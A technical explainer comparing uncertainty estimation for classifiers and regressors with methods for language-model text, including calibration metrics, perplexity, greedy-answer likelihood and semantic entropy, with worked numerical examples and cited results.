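# Uncertainty estimation for classifiers and regressors compared with uncertainty for text written by language models

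## What classifiers, regressors and language models put a probability on

Uncertainty estimation measures how far to trust each prediction of a machine learning model. A hospital with an automatic diagnosis system, for instance, would like to send a doctor the scans that the system is likely to get wrong, so it needs a number that rises with the risk of error. Researchers developed most of the methods for classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list, and regressors, which predict a number. Language models, which write text, came later, and the older methods fit them less well. Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2026) open their tutorial, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, by explaining why techniques that work for classification do not carry over directly to generated text. Much of the reason is that language models assign probabilities to different things than classifiers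 do.

### From one input to a set of probabilities

A neural network that classifies photographs computes one raw score, a logit, for each label on its list. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the labels are cat, dog and fox, and the logits for one photograph are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They form the predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible outputs for one input. The classifier outputs "cat", and its confidence in that answer is 0.67.

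The simplest regressors output a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Others output a mean and a variance, which together define a bell curve. A house-price model might predict a mean of 300,000 euros with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20,000, which puts about 95% of the probability between 260,000 and 340,000. Other models predict quantiles, such as a price the house has a 5% chance of selling below and a price it has a 95% chance of selling below. Quantiles don't require a bell curve, so the uncertainty can be lopsided. Both methods put probability on ranges of numbers, because the chance that the house sells for exactly 300,000 euros and no cents is close to zero.

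A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary and applies the same softmax, so each single step is a classification. The program around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the pick is a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ in reply to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

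$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The sequence probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. When asked for the capital of France, a model might assign "It" a probability of 0.3, then "is" 0.9, "Paris" 0.8 and the end token 0.95. The reply "It is Paris" then has a sequence probability of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.21.

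The program usually samples, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs. The temperature, a constant that divides all logits before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. With the photograph's three logits, a temperature of 2 lowers "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51 and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87, but neither changes the order of the labels. Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest group that reaches a chosen total probability (nucleus sampling). Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, remark that, for the purposes of uncertainty, changing the temperature amounts to changing the language model. A sequence probability is therefore incomplete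 unless the temperature is reported with it.

What a language model's probabilities estimate also depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text, so its probabilities estimate how a text would continue. Developers train most models that the public uses, such as those behind ChatGPT, further on instructions with good answers or on rewards for the replies people prefer. After this post-training, a model's probabilities partly reflect which replies were rewarded, and it is unclear whether they still estimate the frequency of anything.

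### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy condenses a whole predictive distribution into one number:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. For the photograph's label, entropy is 0.83 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10 for three labels.

Entropy measures how spread out the probability is, but not why. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much the model learns, because the input leaves more than one outcome possible, as with a fair coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and more data or knowledge could remove it, as when a classifier is given an animal that was missing from its training pictures. A fifty-fifty prediction has an entropy of 0.69 in both cases, but more training data would help only in the second.

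Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) object in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* that the common use of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" confuses where uncertainty comes from (the data or the model) with whether it can be reduced. For example, disagreement among the people who label the data usually counts as aleatoric, but clearer instructions would reduce it.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two ways, and a score may have one without the other.

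Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use to define it, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. For a regressor the matching demand is that intervals meant to hold the true value 90% of the time do so. The usual measure for classifiers is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

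$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If half the predictions average 0.9 in confidence with 70% right, and the other half average 0.6 with 60% right, the ECE is 0.10.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The scale does not matter, so a score of 3 for every right answer and 2 for every wrong one discriminates perfectly. One measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and if the right answer has the higher score in 18 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

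The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) comes closer to how people use such scores. An evaluator throws out the least certain answer, then the next, and so on, and plots the average quality of the answers that remain. The PRR compares the area under this curve with the area for random rejection and the area for an oracle, an ideal score that always rejects the worst answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

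The PRR is 0.5 when the areas are 0.75 for the score, 0.60 for random rejection and 0.90 for the oracle. Unlike the AUROC, it also works with graded quality, such as a mark for a translation. PRR values from different papers are not strictly comparable because papers stop the curve at different rejection rates. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75% rejected, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50%.

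Ten invented predictions show how far ranking and calibration can come apart:

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

Every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Rejecting the four least certain answers raises accuracy from 60% to 100%, as an oracle would, and the PRR is also 1. However, the calibration is very poor. All ten predictions fall in the bin between 0.9 and 1.0, where the average confidence is 0.954 and the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.35. A score that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for telling which answers to check, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a PRR of 0.

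Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on the use. A company that sends its least certain fifth of answers to human checkers needs only the ranking, while a reader who sees "94% sure" next to an answer needs calibration. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes raw uncertainty scores as good for ranking outputs but confusing to end users. Calibration is also easier to repair than ranking. With enough labelled cases, one can map the scores in the table to realistic frequencies without changing their order, but an adjustment that keeps the order cannot improve a poor ranking.

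### What changes when the output is text

Probability theory distinguishes outcomes from events, and Baan and colleagues apply this distinction to text generation. When someone rolls a die, the outcomes are the six faces. "The roll is odd" is an event, a set of three outcomes, and its probability is the sum of theirs. A classifier's user mostly wants the probability of an outcome, such as "cat", which the softmax gives directly. A regressor's user wants the probability of an event, such as a price between 280,000 and 320,000 euros. Because numbers are ordered, two endpoints define this event, and its probability can be calculated from the predicted distribution. A language model's outcomes are strings, but its user wants the probability of an event such as "the reply names Paris", which includes every string that names Paris, and the model does not output that probability.

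Entropy over strings can overstate a language model's uncertainty, partly because different strings can mean the same thing. Class labels are mutually exclusive, so an image in class 17 is not also in class 29, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put it in *Semantic Uncertainty*. But "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are different strings that give the same answer. A model that divides its probability between them has high entropy over strings but no uncertainty about the capital. Semantic entropy addresses this by adding up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning before computing the entropy.

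Nobody can compute that sum in full for text, because there are too many possible texts to list. Their number grows exponentially with length (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024, *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of just 20 tokens. Researchers instead sample a few texts for each question, typically starting from the low double digits because each one requires a full run of the model, and use the sample to approximate the distribution. A classifier's entropy can be calculated exactly from the softmax, but the corresponding figure for text is an estimate with its own error, and the sample may miss a fairly likely answer altogether.

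Texts also vary in length. Each additional token multiplies the sequence probability by a number no greater than one, so a long correct reply can easily have a lower probability than a short wrong one.

Some questions have several right answers, such as Goloburda and colleagues' example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model's sampled answers may include camels, scorpions and fennec foxes, all correct, but a method that measures uncertainty by disagreement among samples will still flag the question as uncertain. They cite an earlier finding that the probability of a model's top answer falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the total probability of all valid answers stays about the same. Classification can have this problem too, since two people may give the same sentence different but equally defensible labels, but the list of labels limits the variety.

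Finally, an evaluator can check a predicted label by comparing it with the recorded one, but needs a correctness function to check a generated answer. This function is a rule, a program or a judge that decides whether the answer counts as right, and its mistakes affect both AUROC and ECE. Herbold and Lemmerich treat the reader's interpretation as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the wording of the prompt and the random sampling of tokens.

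### When a language model is a classifier

These differences come from the kind of output, not the kind of model. They all disappear when a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The possible outputs are then A, B, C and D, which are mutually exclusive and each one token long. Exactly one is right, and checking the reply means comparing two letters. The next-token probabilities over the four letters are a predictive distribution in the ordinary sense, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, describe it as often calibrated in base models. Kuhn and colleagues likewise observe that the conventional uncertainty methods apply without modification when researchers turn a language model into a text classifier or regressor.

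Multiple-choice questions make it possible to test a language model's probabilities without the complications of free text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. They took four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and read off the probability of each letter as the next token. They computed the ECE over all four letters instead of only the chosen one. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from about 68% in the base versions to about 73% in the post-trained versions under their usual chat format, while the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters but only from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 with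 70 billion. When the post-trained models received the base models' plain prompt, their average ECE was still 0.19, so most of the increase came from post-training and a smaller part from the chat format.

Paraphrase, length and the choice of judge cannot explain that loss, because each answer is a single letter. Poor calibration in post-trained models is therefore a separate problem from the difficulties of free text, and both can affect the same open-ended question.

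A good result on multiple-choice letters does not automatically extend to free-text answers. The probability of "B" is the probability of that letter given the four options, and without them the model might write an answer that matches none of them. Free text can still be sorted into classes. Nakkiran and colleagues use a second language model to reduce each sampled reply to a short standard answer, then count how often each answer occurs. This gives a classifier again, but its classes depend on which answers the second model treats as the same.

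## Reading confidence from the output probabilities

The way to estimate uncertainty with the least compute is to run one model once and use the probabilities it already computes. A classifier's softmax provides a usable estimate, while a regressor needs an extra output and a different training loss to provide one. A language model computes a probability for every token, but combining these into one number for the whole answer is difficult.

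### The top probability of a classifier

The simplest confidence score for a classifier is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the label it chose (0.67 for the photograph of the cat). The usual alternative is entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice the choice seems to matter little. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried both the top probability and an entropy-like score and found the results highly correlated.

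Their main experiment measured how well the top probability separates right labels from wrong ones. They trained ordinary image classifiers on three standard datasets and recorded the top probability for every test image:

| Dataset | Share of wrong labels | AUROC | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 labels) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 labels) | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
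| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 labels) | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |

The output probabilities rank predictions well, but their values are misleading. For example, a digit classifier's average confidence on its mistakes was 86%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such high values to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

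Even when the AUROC is high, most flagged cases can be correctly classified if errors are rare. On MNIST, about half of the digits flagged for low confidence were misclassified, averaged over the possible cut-offs, compared with 1.7% of digits flagged at random.

The softmax has to divide all the probability among the listed labels, even when none of them fits. The digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the top probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The top probability did much worse on inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from weblogs, and its top probability separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.61.

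Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the top probability as a general-purpose baseline that was "nontrivial to surpass".

### Teaching a regressor to predict its own error

A predicted mean contains no information about how far off it may be. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution*, therefore gave a network a second output. For each input $x$ the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define a bell curve with the density

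$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Training should make the observed values as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of this density:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is zero when $\sigma^2 = (y-\mu)^2$, so the best variance over many similar inputs is the average squared error. The network learns how large its errors usually are for each kind of input, even though the training data contain no variances.

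Suppose the model predicts a mean of 300,000 euros for a house that sells for 340,000, an error of 4 in units of 10,000 euros. Without the constant, the loss is 2.69 for a standard deviation of 2, 1.89 for a standard deviation of 4 and 2.20 for a standard deviation of 8. The first term penalizes needless caution, and the second penalizes overconfidence.

One weakness of this method is that it assumes a bell curve, even when the possible values fall into separate groups. If a plot of land will sell for either 250,000 or 400,000 euros, depending on a planning decision that could go either way, the best bell curve has a mean of 325,000 and a standard deviation of 75,000. The curve therefore peaks at 325,000 euros, although the land will not sell for that price.

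Training can also make the predicted variance too large or too small. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$, so quadrupling the standard deviation divides the correction to the mean by sixteen. A network with poor early predictions for some inputs can raise their variance and then hardly improve their means, so the bad fit looks like noise in the data. If a network is large enough to memorise its training data, its variance shrinks towards zero along with its training errors, and the intervals for new houses are much too narrow.

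Quantile outputs avoid the bell curve. To predict the value $q$ that the outcome has a chance $\tau$ of falling below, developers train the network with the pinball loss:

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For the 95% quantile, each euro by which the price exceeds the prediction costs 0.95, and each euro by which it falls short costs 0.05. Raising $q$ by one euro saves $\tau$ whenever the price is above $q$ and costs $1-\tau$ whenever it is below. The average loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

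$$\tau \, P(y > q) = (1-\tau)\, P(y < q), \quad\text{which gives}\quad P(y < q) = \tau$$

Quantiles also have weaknesses. Unless its design prevents it, a network can predict a 5% quantile above its 95% quantile for the same house. Extreme quantiles depend on very few cases, since only about ten of 1,000 sales fall below the 1% quantile. Two quantiles also don't show how far outside them a price might fall. Whichever loss the developers choose, a nominal 90% interval may contain far fewer than 90% of new prices, particularly for houses unlike those in the training data.

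### One number for a whole text

A language model's sequence probability is the direct counterpart of a classifier's top softmax probability. It is the product of the token probabilities, which is extremely small for a text of several hundred tokens, so programs usually store its negative logarithm. This equals the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities, and larger values mean more uncertainty. For the earlier reply "It is Paris", the sum is 1.58.

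Perplexity divides this sum by the number of tokens and then reverses the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The perplexity of "It is Paris" is 1.49, which means that, on average, each token was about as uncertain as an even choice between 1.49 options. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.67, and perplexity is one divided by that mean.

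Both scores use only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the text. Mean token entropy also uses the alternatives. It takes the entropy of the full next-token distribution at every step and averages over the steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr)$$

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69 when a single alternative has the other half and 4.15 when a thousand alternatives share it equally. Calculating the entropy requires the whole distribution, which companies often don't provide. For *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) could get only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI and DeepSeek. They assigned the remaining probability to a single "other" token and note that the resulting entropies are probably slightly too low.

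Their experiment also shows how easily people can misread a token probability. They gave two models, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model, ten prompts about games of chance and random choices, and collected five replies to each. Every reply was valid, but the models' probabilities were far from the true ones. GPT-4.1 put almost all its probability on "heads" for a coin flip and 0.96 on "4" for the roll of a die, where the true chance is 0.17. Asking for a *fair* die only lowered the 0.96 to 0.92. These figures are reasonable estimates of whether "4" is an acceptable reply, but badly wrong as estimates of how often a die shows a four.

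### Why entropy over all strings needs sampling

Mean token entropy follows a single text. The entropy over whole texts also covers everything else the model could have written, which is far too much to add up. But this entropy is also the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over texts drawn from the model, so $N$ sampled texts give an estimate:

$$H \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y^{(n)} \mid x)$$

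*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2021) develops estimates of this kind for translation and speech recognition, using ensembles of models. Kuhn and colleagues apply the same formula to samples from one model, because training several large language models is usually too expensive.

Kuhn and colleagues also point out that the estimate is unreliable because improbable texts have very large negative logarithms, which dominate the average. Suppose a model gives one text a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among a million others. The true entropy is 1.71. Ten samples have a 35% chance of containing only the common text, which gives an estimate of 0.11. With one rare text among the ten, the estimate is about right, and with two it rises to 3.31. Two questions with identical uncertainty could therefore receive very different scores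 by chance.

### What to do about length

Suppose a model gives a three-token answer with a probability of 0.9 for each token, and a twenty-token answer with 0.95 for each token. The sequence probabilities are 0.729 and 0.358, so the short answer looks about twice as certain. Perplexity averages per token, and by that measure the long answer looks more certain because its perplexity is lower, at 1.05 compared with 1.11.

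Neither order is right in general. If the long answer is a list of twenty independent facts and each token probability is the chance that one of them is right, the whole list has a 0.358 chance of being right, so the product is the better score. If the long answer contains one fact inside a polite sentence, the product lowers the score because of the polite words.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret averaging as an assumption that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. They consider this approximately true in some cases but doubtful for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers, where longer answers may well be less certain. They add that averaging has worked in practice but so far has little theoretical justification.

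Averaging can also hide the one token that matters. In a twenty-token answer, nineteen tokens might have a probability of 0.99 while the name that answers the question has a probability of 0.3. The perplexity is 1.07, which is better than that of the three-token answer above, despite the doubtful name. The sequence probability of 0.25 does reflect the doubt, but an answer with no doubtful words can have the same sequence probability just because it is longer.

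### Paraphrases, odd winners and filler words

Kuhn and colleagues give an example of how wording distorts these scores. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the model would give Paris a total probability of 0.9, but the top string would still have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy over strings would still be 0.94.

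Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in their paper *Surface Form Competition*. They studied multiple-choice questions for which a program compares the probability of each option's full text, not just its letter. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Their remedy divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in to an answer. The result measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so unusual wording counts against it less. This helps when there is a list of options to compare, which an open question does not have.

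When the probability of a correct answer is split across several wordings, a wrong answer can become the most probable string. If the correct answer is Paris, a model might give "Rome" a probability of 0.25 and spread the other 0.75 evenly over five ways of naming Paris. Each of those has a probability of only 0.15, so "Rome" is the most probable string.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe an extreme case in machine translation. They searched exactly for the model's most probable translation of each sentence in a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. Length and paraphrase together can produce such a result. A good translation of 25 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a sequence probability of about 0.004, because the total probability is also spread over many equally good versions.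 Ending the translation immediately is more probable if the end token has a probability of 0.005 at the start. Translation programs of the time mostly avoided this because their approximate search did not find the most probable translation.

Words also differ in how much they affect a sentence's meaning. In a paper on generating diverse answers, Aichberger and colleagues use the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity". Replacing "proposed" with "introduced" keeps the meaning, while replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" changes it. But sequence probability and perplexity give both words equal weight. If "proposed" has a probability of 0.4 and "Einstein" 0.95, swapping the two values doesn't change the scores, although only a low probability for "Einstein" is a concern.

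One fix is to give important tokens more weight, as a method called MARS does. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested MARS on TriviaQA with four small open-weight models. Its AUROC was within 0.01 of plain perplexity's on three models and about 0.02 lower on the fourth. However, this is a weak test of the idea, because TriviaQA answers are a few words long and contain little filler to discount.

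### The case for one greedy answer

Despite these problems, Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the probability of a single answer is among the best scores available, provided that the answer is chosen appropriately.

Their argument starts from scoring rules, which are functions that grade a probabilistic prediction against an outcome. If the grade is the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, the average grade over the model's own texts is the entropy. Aichberger and colleagues use the zero-one score instead, which is 0 when the text is the model's most probable text $y^*$ and 1 otherwise. Its average is

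$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

This is the same quantity as one minus a classifier's maximum softmax probability. It depends on only one text, but finding that text is hard. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the search as about as difficult in practice as computing the other measures.

The proposed shortcut is greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. The negative logarithm of the resulting text's probability is the score, which they call G-NLL:

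$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. If the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, and their most probable continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, greedy decoding finds a text with probability 0.30 and misses one with probability 0.36. To see how much this matters, Aichberger and colleagues built artificial distributions small enough to calculate exactly, with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and texts four tokens long. Greedy decoding usually came close to the maximum probability, while entropy estimates varied a lot even with several samples.

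The experiments covered six language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sets of factual questions and one set of elementary maths problems. G-NLL used one greedy answer per question, while the competing methods used ten sampled answers. Averaged over all settings, the AUROC was 0.721 for G-NLL, 0.707 for the best competitor (a version of semantic entropy that only counts the answers in each meaning cluster) and 0.677 for entropy over strings. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings. The exceptions were all three settings with the largest instruction-tuned model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and both full-sentence settings with Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture.

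G-NLL's lead is small, and although it was statistically significant on average, it was significant in only five of the individual settings. The better argument for G-NLL is that it needs only a tenth as many generated answers and no clustering. It does worse on longer answers. With the same language model as judge, its AUROC averaged about 0.72 for short phrases and 0.62 for full sentences. The best competitor fell by about as much, so sampling did not prevent the drop.

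On TriviaQA, the probability of a greedy answer predicted errors much better than that of a randomly sampled one. The probability of an answer from beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and so comes closer to the most probable one, predicted errors slightly better still. There was no sign of the empty outputs that Stahlberg and Byrne found in translation, perhaps because correct trivia answers are themselves very short.

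The larger comparison by Ou and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. They ranked 16 methods by their average results on trivia, maths and programming tasks, with the models answering directly instead of reasoning first. Sequence probability ranked just behind two methods that compare sampled answers, and ahead of every other method that needs only one answer. But its AUROC on TriviaQA depended heavily on the model:

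| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.590 | 0.814 |

The three low-compute scores rise and fall together, so the choice of score matters less than which model produced the probabilities. On the programming problems, which have many correct solutions, sequence probability was close to chance for both Qwen models (0.56 and 0.48), and semantic entropy did no better.

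It is unclear why the low-compute scores do so badly on the Llama models. Aichberger and colleagues found that G-NLL beat semantic entropy on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so the model family alone can't explain this. The two experiments also used different prompting and marking methods. Anyone who wants to rely on the probability of a single greedy answer should first test that score on labelled answers from the same model, prompt and task.

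## Measuring agreement in meaning across sampled answers

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to deal with paraphrases. It measures how much several sampled answers to the same question disagree in meaning. Most later methods of this kind change one step of the procedure but share its main weakness, which is that a model looks certain when it repeats the same wrong answer every time.

### From sampled answers to one number

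A program first samples several answers to the same question from the model, usually ten. At a very low temperature, nearly all samples are identical, so there is little disagreement to measure. At a high temperature, the samples vary more but are less often right. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5.

The program then uses entailment to check which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" entails "Paris is the capital of France", but not the reverse. Two answers count as having the same meaning only if each entails the other. A smaller language model tests for entailment, having been trained on pairs of sentences that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It is given the question with each answer, because an answer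 like "Paris" is not a full statement on its own.

Clustering is simple after that. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing meaning cluster, adds it to the first cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and takes the entropy over clusters:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

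In Kuhn and colleagues' example of the capital of France, "Paris" (probability 0.5) and "It's Paris" (0.4) form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, and "London" forms another with 0.1. The entropy was 0.94 over the three strings, but over the two clusters it is only

$$-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.33$$

The entropy estimate depends on the entailment model's decisions. It is too high when the model separates paraphrases and too low when the model groups answers with different meanings. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

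### Two ways to estimate the entropy

The formula above requires the probability of every possible meaning, but a program only sees the clusters in its sample. Kuhn and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation that averages over the set $C$ of distinct clusters found:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

They describe this as an unbiased estimate, but it fails on their own example. With clusters of 0.9 and 0.1 it gives

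$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\log 0.9 + \log 0.1) = 1.20$$

The true value is 0.33, and two clusters cannot have an entropy above 0.69. The approximation is wrong because it gives "London" the same weight as "Paris", although the model generates "Paris" nine times as often. Averaging over all the samples, instead of using one term per distinct cluster, would correct this. The error grows as the second meaning becomes rarer. For clusters with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the approximation gives 3.45, while the true entropy is 0.008.

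In their paper on generating diverse answers, Aichberger and colleagues also call this estimator improper. They estimate each cluster's probability from the sampled answers and then apply the ordinary entropy formula, which improved their results.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the ordinary formula too, after dividing each cluster's total by the sum over all clusters:

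$$P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(C_j \mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\log P(C_i \mid x)$$

Dividing each cluster's value by the total matters because averaging the log probabilities per token, which corrects for length, produces values that no longer sum to one. If "It's Paris" has two tokens, its length-corrected value is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63. Adding the 0.5 for "Paris" would give the cluster a "probability" of 1.13. After the division, the two clusters have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, and the semantic entropy is 0.28.

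A second version, discrete semantic entropy, calculates entropy from the share of sampled answers in each cluster rather than from token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. Nine answers naming Paris and one naming London again give an entropy of 0.33.

### What semantic entropy predicts

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models, with ten samples per question. For the largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of distinct meanings alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

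Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six open-weight, post-trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and elementary maths. They withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each of 400 questions per dataset, a model generated ten sentence-length answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1. They marked only the low-temperature answer as right or wrong, and they used GPT-3.5 to decide entailment.

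Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict errors. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one. Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

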